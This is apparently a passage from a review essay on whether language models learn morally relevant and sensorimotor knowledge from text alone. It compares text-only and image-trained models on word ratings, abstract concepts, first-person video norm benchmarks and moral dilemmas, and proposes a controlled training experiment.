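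Two cases are very few, but a larger comparison by Taber-Thomas and colleagues in 2014 supports the same conclusion. People whose brain damage occurred during development were more likely than others to approve of breaking moral rules or hurting someone for their own benefit, while people injured as adults rejected such acts, as most people do.

One explanation is that emotion matters more for learning morality than for remembering it. EVR had 35 years to learn how to treat people before his injury, and he kept much of that knowledge. The two people injured as infants heard the same rules as their siblings but apparently didn't learn to treat other people's interests as reasons. But early damage may also affect planning and the ability to learn from punishment, so their poor moral reasoning can't be attributed to missing emotions alone.

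If language models have no feelings, they are more like the people injured in infancy than like EVR, because they never had any. Yet Kasat and colleagues found that models' answers to moral dilemmas resemble Kohlberg's highest stages, not the lowest. A model must therefore learn to give such answers in some other way, and the childhood cases are a poor guide to what it will write. Those cases do suggest that a learner can hear the rules throughout childhood and still behave badly.

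### How far the comparison goes

Losing one sense or kind of feeling often leaves people's moral judgments about clear cases intact. It is more likely to impair their estimates of how much something hurts, their concern for others or their conduct. The people injured in infancy are the main exception, because their judgments were impaired too.

These cases count against the claim that nobody can learn about something without experiencing it directly. They don't show that text alone is enough, because everyone in these studies had other ways to learn. Trott stresses that the research on blindness is not meant to equate blind people with language models. Blind people can hear and touch things, and touch makes a difference. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* found that blind people used gestures about as often as sighted people to represent objects they could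 handle, but less often for animals and for objects they couldn't handle.

The pain-insensitive patients could see a grimace and had other feelings to draw on. The psychopathic offenders could still be hurt by others and could ruin their own lives through their choices. People in all of these groups learned to speak from others who answered and corrected them. A blind person can hear a child cry, and a person who has never felt pain can also see her wince. A text-only model has only written descriptions of these reactions, so it may have much more trouble than any of these groups.

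The model has the advantage of learning from far more language than any person could read or hear, so it may have learned things from text that a blind person hasn't learned from conversation. Hauptman and colleagues report that only half of the blind participants in earlier research called bananas yellow and polar bears white, while a text-only version of GPT-4 gives the right colors even for aardvarks and axolotls.

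## Text-only models compared with models that see

Comparing language models that learned only from text with models that learned from text and images can help show what language provides by itself, which studies of people can't isolate. Most of this research compares the models on word meanings. Research on norms is newer and mostly tests how well models that accept images judge what the images show.

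### Ratings of words

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models' ratings of about 4,442 English words with ratings that other researchers had collected from people. The ratings cover 18 features:

- seven that don't mention a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine a word is
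- six sensory features, which record how strongly people experience something by sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or sensations inside the body
- five motor features, which record how strongly people experience it by moving their legs, hands, mouth, torso or head

GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM were trained on text alone, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were also trained on images. The researchers gave the models nearly the same instructions they gave people. When they asked a model how strongly it experienced a word through its senses, it replied that it had no body, so they instead asked how strongly human beings experience the word.

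Here are some of the correlations with people's average ratings:

| Feature | GPT-3.5 (text only) | GPT-4 (text and images) |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Excitement | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Feeling of control | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Concreteness | 0.71 | 0.93 |

Pleasantness is probably the closest of these to moral judgment, and GPT-3.5 matched people's ratings of it very well without any images. All four models did worse on sensory and motor features. GPT-4's correlation was 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for movements of the hands and arms.

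The researchers also tested whether a model agreed with individual people as well as those people agreed with each other. In 16 of 28 comparisons on the seven features in the first group, they found no evidence that the model did worse. The same was true of 4 of 24 comparisons on sensory features and 2 of 20 on motor features, and all six involved GPT-4.

This standard is easier to meet than it sounds, because each person's ratings include personal variation. If two people's ratings typically correlate at 0.5, a model that gave the exact average of everyone's ratings would correlate with each person's at about 0.71. A model can therefore agree with individuals as well as they agree with each other without closely matching the average.

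### Comparing patterns of meaning

People consider pasta more similar to noodles than to roses, and no single rating captures this. Representational similarity analysis compares such patterns of likeness in four steps:

1. List a word's ratings for one group of features, such as the six senses.
2. Calculate the distance between the lists for every pair of words, by squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root.
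3. Do the same with the model's ratings.
4. Correlate the two sets of distances.

Suppose people rate pasta 5 for taste and 2 for smell, noodles 5 and 1, and roses 1 and 5. A model rates pasta 4 and 4, noodles 4 and 1, and roses 4 and 5. These made-up ratings give the following distances:

| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pasta and noodles | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Pasta and roses | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Noodles and roses | 5.7 | 4.0 |

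Xu and colleagues used a correlation that depends only on the order of the distances. Noodles and roses are furthest apart in both columns, but the other two pairs are in the opposite order, so the correlation is 0.5.

They report that the models were most similar to people on the first group of features, less similar on the sensory ones, and least similar on the motor ones, though the drops were uneven. Compared with the first group, the average correlation in the two OpenAI models was only about 0.02 lower for sensory features but about 0.21 lower for motor features. In the two Google models it was more than 0.2 lower for both, with no clear difference between sensory and motor features. The researchers suggest that people seldom describe movements in writing, or that learning about movement requires a body. If the first explanation is right, more detailed text would help.

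### Whether the images made the difference

To estimate the effect of images, the researchers measured how much closer GPT-4 was to people than GPT-3.5 on each of the 18 features, then checked whether the gains were larger for features that people associate with sight. Ease of imagining and concreteness are strongly associated with sight, while taste and torso movements have almost no association with it. The strength of this association accounted for 70% of the variation in the gains between the OpenAI models and 26% between the Google models.

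We would expect this pattern if images helped, but the models also differed in other ways. GPT-4 was newer, more capable and probably much larger than GPT-3.5. Some features also had less room for improvement, such as pleasantness, on which GPT-3.5 already scored 0.90. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the effect of images because the companies publish so little about how they train their models.

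Their paper also contains a result that counts against the explanation. DeepSeek-V3, a newer model trained only on text, performed comparably to GPT-4. If this also holds for the visual features, a model trained without images can come as close to people as GPT-4 does.

Learning from images doesn't guarantee good ratings either. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model that accepts images. Its ratings of how strongly people experience things by sight correlated at −0.08 with people's own ratings, which is no better than guessing.

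Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned it on people's ratings of 2,358 words. On a separate set of words, the similarity between its pattern of distances and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Fine-tuning on Dutch ratings raised the similarity for English words to 0.58. The ratings are only numbers attached to words, so they gave the model no new sensory input. The model probably already had much of the information and learned to express it as ratings. In keeping with this, fine-tuning on questions and answers about the same subject improved its ratings much less.

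### What models mention without being asked

Most words for moral ideas, such as "justice", are abstract and name things that can't be photographed. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) studied abstract words by repeating two experiments in which people had listed what a word brought to mind. In the first, 21 language models each gave four properties, situations or associations for 293 abstract nouns. Another language model sorted the answers into four categories: senses and movement, feelings and other internal states, social matters, and purely verbal associations.

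The researchers then calculated each category's share of the answers for each word. If feelings make up half of people's answers for "grief" but a tenth for "theory", a model that resembles people should show a similar difference. For each category, they correlated the model's shares with people's across all the words, then averaged the four correlations.

| Task | Best model | Expected between two groups of people |
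|---|---|---|
| Free answers, first experiment | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| Free answers, second experiment | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Ratings on features named by the researchers | 0.76 | 0.89 |

In their free answers, the models gave more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did. They mentioned the senses and movement about as often as people, but often for different words. Larger models were no better, and models from different companies resembled one another much more than they resembled people. When human coders re-sorted the answers of three models, the correlations hardly changed, so the language model's sorting does not explain the mismatch with people.

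The models did much better when they only had to rate 751 nouns on 14 named features, including emotion and morality, and on this task larger models did outperform smaller ones. Chlapanis and colleagues also found internal features in Google's Gemma models that tracked people's ratings. Strengthening one of these features made the model give more answers of the corresponding kind. The models apparently contain a lot of information about which ideas involve feelings, but their answers don't include it the way people's do.

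Fine-tuning may be part of the reason. An assistant trained to be informative might respond to "justice" with something like a dictionary entry, while a person might remember being cheated. Comparing assistants with base models would help test this.

The ability to process images doesn't seem to solve the problem. The 21 models include Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which all accept images and still fall far short of people. Chlapanis and colleagues also cite 2021 research by Pezzelle and colleagues, who found that training on images brought models closer to people on pairs of concrete words but helped little with abstract ones.

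The difference between free answers and ratings also matters for moral sensitivity. A model asked to rate betrayal may correctly rate it as highly emotional, but when it gives advice about a broken confidence, it may leave out how hurt the friend will be.

### Human-like concepts from text alone

Other evidence is more favorable to text. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied base models trained only to predict text. They described something, such as a glowing round object in the night sky, and had the model produce the word for it. Llama 3 70B was right 80% of the time after one example and 89% after 24. The researchers treated the model's internal activity at that point as its representation of the concept.

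They used these representations to predict people's ratings of things, such as how fast various animals are. Across 52 combinations of category and feature, the median correlation with those ratings was 0.82.

The representations were less successful at predicting which of three pictured objects people would pick as the odd one out. They predicted 52% of the choices. Chance is 33%, and the ceiling is about 68% because people don't always agree. The model did worst when people had relied on color or texture. People born blind also differ most from sighted people in their knowledge of color.

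These findings are compatible with the grounding gap. Xu, Zhang and colleagues worked mainly with objects, while Chlapanis and colleagues used abstract words. Xu, Zhang and colleagues also note that a model doesn't necessarily use these representations when it writes ordinary text. A text-only model can therefore represent human concepts well and still answer an open question differently from a person.

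### First-person video and norms

A model that rates words as people do might still misjudge a real scene. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests judgments about what to do in everyday physical situations, using 1,853 questions about 1,077 short videos filmed by people wearing cameras. In one video, a hiking companion is stuck in the mud. Helping is cooperative, but going straight in could leave both people stuck, so the best option is to reach dry ground first.

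For each video, a model has to choose the best of five actions and the best of five justifications, and mark all the actions that would be sensible. A language model wrote most of the options. The researchers removed questions that a model could answer without the video, and two people checked each of the rest. The annotators were all American, and the researchers call the benchmark descriptive.

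The table shows how often each model chose both the right action and the right justification. In the middle column, each model received a written description of the video instead of the video.

| Model | Question only | Written description | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 12.2% | 14.7% | 41.7% |
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.2% | 30.7% | 45.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | – | 23.9% | 36.0% |
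| o3-mini | 15.0% | 41.5% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.1% | – | 53.7% |
| People | – | – | 92.4% |

Video helped all four models that took the test both ways. Rezaei and colleagues conclude that language has a fundamental limitation in conveying things like spatial relationships and visible emotion. But Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of the weaker models, wrote all the descriptions, so the scores in the middle column partly depend on how much its descriptions captured. A careful human might have written much better ones. o3-mini, a model with extra training in reasoning, did slightly better from these descriptions than GPT-4o did from the video.

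Video did not improve the models' scores on the third task. The score is the number of actions that both the model and the annotators marked as sensible, divided by the number that either marked. GPT-4o scored 66.0% from the description and 59.6% from the video. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also did slightly better from the description, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did about the same either way. People scored 85.1%. Video therefore seems to have helped models pick the best action, but not recognize which actions would be acceptable.

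These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do much better.

### Seeing or judging

To find out why models failed, Rezaei and colleagues read the written reasoning of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 100 questions. They attribute more than 70% of the errors to poor judgment about norms and less than 25% to perception. Most often, a model misjudged which actions were sensible. In other cases it prioritized the wrong norm. Errors of this second kind made up a larger share of the better model's mistakes, and a still larger share of people's mistakes.

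These percentages make the boundary between seeing and judging look clearer than it is, because the researchers count misreading a situation as a failure of normative reasoning. In one of their examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro mistook a scene for a leg-press exercise and chose to help with the lift. Helping would have been reasonable if someone had been lifting weights, so most people would call the error a failure to see the situation correctly.

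The format also made it harder for the models to see what was happening. They received one frame per second, combined into a single image, with no sound. They could easily miss a sharp tone of voice or a brief flinch, and their written reasoning wouldn't mention cues they had never received.

A separate result gives some support for attributing the errors to judgment. Five examples from similar situations raised GPT-4o's score from 39.8% to 49.2%, while randomly chosen examples raised it only to 41.3%. The video was the same in each case, so the relevant examples must have helped the model interpret the scene or choose between norms.

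*EgoGapBench* (2026) added a fifth option to 543 EgoNormia questions, an action that somebody performs in the video. In one set of results, models chose the added action 35% of the time and the correct answer 42% of the time. When the added action came from an unrelated video, they chose it 10% of the time and were right 58% of the time. In a second set of results, accuracy was 32% with an action from the same video and 63% with one from an unrelated video.

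In these cases, the models probably recognized the action on the screen. They mistakenly chose what someone was doing instead of what the person wearing the camera should do. Sharper video wouldn't prevent this mistake. For example, if a man in the video is shouting at a waiter, a model with this tendency might recommend shouting.

### The same dilemma in words and pictures

EgoNormia can't show how a model would judge a scene if it had all the same facts in writing. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) came closer to this comparison in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*. They generated 84,240 versions of 23 dilemmas, varying the number of lives at stake, who the characters were, and whether the person deciding would benefit. Six models that accept images judged the dilemmas in three forms:

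- a short text
- a picture in the style of a video game, with the text of the dilemma written in it
- a caption, which the model wrote by describing the picture and copying out its text, and then used to decide

With text, most of the models were more willing to sacrifice some people when doing so would save many others. Llama 3.2 90B's probability of acting was about 0.1 when acting would save one person and kill ten, and about 0.6 when it would save ten and kill one. With pictures, its probability of acting stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 whatever the numbers were. LLaVA, an open research model, showed the largest difference, rarely acting in the text version but almost always acting when it saw the picture.

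Pictures also affected how models treated harm used as a means. In the text version, Llama's odds of acting were about 34% lower when someone would be harmed as a means of saving others. They were 21% lower with captions and 6% higher with pictures. Pictures also weakened preferences between characters. The models strongly preferred saving humans over animals in the text version, but this preference largely disappeared with pictures.

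All six models could copy the text out of the pictures with more than 95% similarity, so poor reading is unlikely to explain these changes. Yang and colleagues suggest that developers apply safety training mostly to text, so its effects don't carry over to images. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash support this, since it often refused in the text and caption versions but almost never with pictures. Yang and colleagues also compare the effect of pictures to fast, intuitive thinking in people, but the experiment offers little evidence for that comparison.

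The study is limited because the picture contains the whole dilemma in writing, so a model never has to notice a morally relevant fact by looking. The experiment shows that a model can make worse moral judgments when it gets the facts from an image, but not whether it would recognize those facts in a real scene.

The comparison also can't separate the effect of the scenery from the effect of reading words in an image. Showing models the same text on a blank background would separate the two. If the models judged that version as they judged plain text, the scenery would be the cause of the difference. The caption version also had models write out the situation before answering, and that step alone might have improved their answers.

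Gemini 2.5 Flash was an exception and weighed numbers of lives fairly consistently in all three forms. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters was also more consistent than one with 8 billion, so the problem may shrink as models improve. But all six models had learned from images, so the results are good evidence that such training doesn't ensure a model will apply what it learned about morality from text to what it sees.

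### Agents that have to discover the norms

A robot in someone's home needs to follow norms that nobody has told it about. *NormAct* (2026) tests how well embodied agents do this. Its researchers also trained a small model to look at a first-person image and write two sentences, one about the scene and one about the norms that apply. They trained only the part of the model that processes language, not the part that processes images. This makes sense if the model can already see the relevant objects and only needs to learn to connect them to a norm.

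*NormGym* (2026) tests whether agents can learn norms through social interaction, for example about who may have access to something or how to share it out. An agent succeeds only if it completes the task and also follows the norm. Each range below covers the two figures that the researchers report for each agent:

| Agent | Completed the task | Completed it and followed the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96–97% | 51–55% |
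| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83–86% | 41–44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88–90% | 17–24% |
| Language model that knew the norms | 97–100% | 89–91% |
| People | 100% | 88% |

These models are much newer than the ones in EgoNormia, but they still do much worse than people. Their main difficulty seems to be working out what the norm is. Claude Opus 5 completed nearly all the tasks, so the gap can't result mainly from an inability to act. A language model that already had the norms did about as well as people, so the norms aren't too hard for such a model to follow. Ordinary text covers common norms well, but an agent can't learn from it which shelf in a particular kitchen belongs to which housemate.

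Models may judge physical harm more easily than subtler norms. Rezaei and colleagues report that models did relatively well on questions about safety and worst on those about making their intentions clear to others. People write a lot about hot stoves and sharp knives, but much less about how to show someone in a narrow corridor that you will let them pass.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies used moral cases to compare models that differed only in whether they learned from images. Xu, Peng and colleagues compared commercial models that differed in many ways, and tested them on words. Yang and colleagues changed the form of the dilemma but not the model's training.

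A better experiment would start with one text-only model and make three copies of it. Each copy would get the same amount of further training:

1. The first would learn from captions of pictures and videos, without the pictures or videos.
2. The second would learn from the same captions together with the matching pictures and videos.
3. The third would get the same material as the second, but with the captions attached to the wrong pictures and videos.

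The first copy is needed because captions are text, and a model could learn new facts from them without seeing any images. The third would show whether processing images changes a model's answers even when the images reveal nothing useful about what the words refer to. Researchers would need to repeat the training several times, because two runs with the same setup can produce somewhat different models.

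All three copies would then judge the same written cases. In some, the verdict would depend on a physical fact that people rarely write down, such as whether a toddler can reach a pan at the back of the stove. In others, it would depend on a promise or a debt. Each case would have a second version with one relevant change, such as moving the pan to the front.

If images mainly fill in missing facts, the second copy should do better than the others on the pan case but not the promise case. If seeing people get hurt gives a model a better grasp of harm in general, the advantage should extend to cases of pain and cruelty where the physical layout doesn't matter. If the second copy has no advantage anywhere, the captions probably contained whatever the images could teach about these cases.

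A second test would use pictures to compare the copy that learned from matching pictures with a text-only copy given a person's description of each picture. The relevant fact would have to be visible without any writing in the picture. Some of the material could come from the Moralise dataset, which *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (2026) uses for a different purpose. It has 2,566 image-text pairs from natural sources, labeled by whether the moral violation is mainly in the text or in the image.

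The training would be expensive but feasible. Tice and colleagues pretrained four matched models from scratch, while this experiment would require only further training of an existing model.
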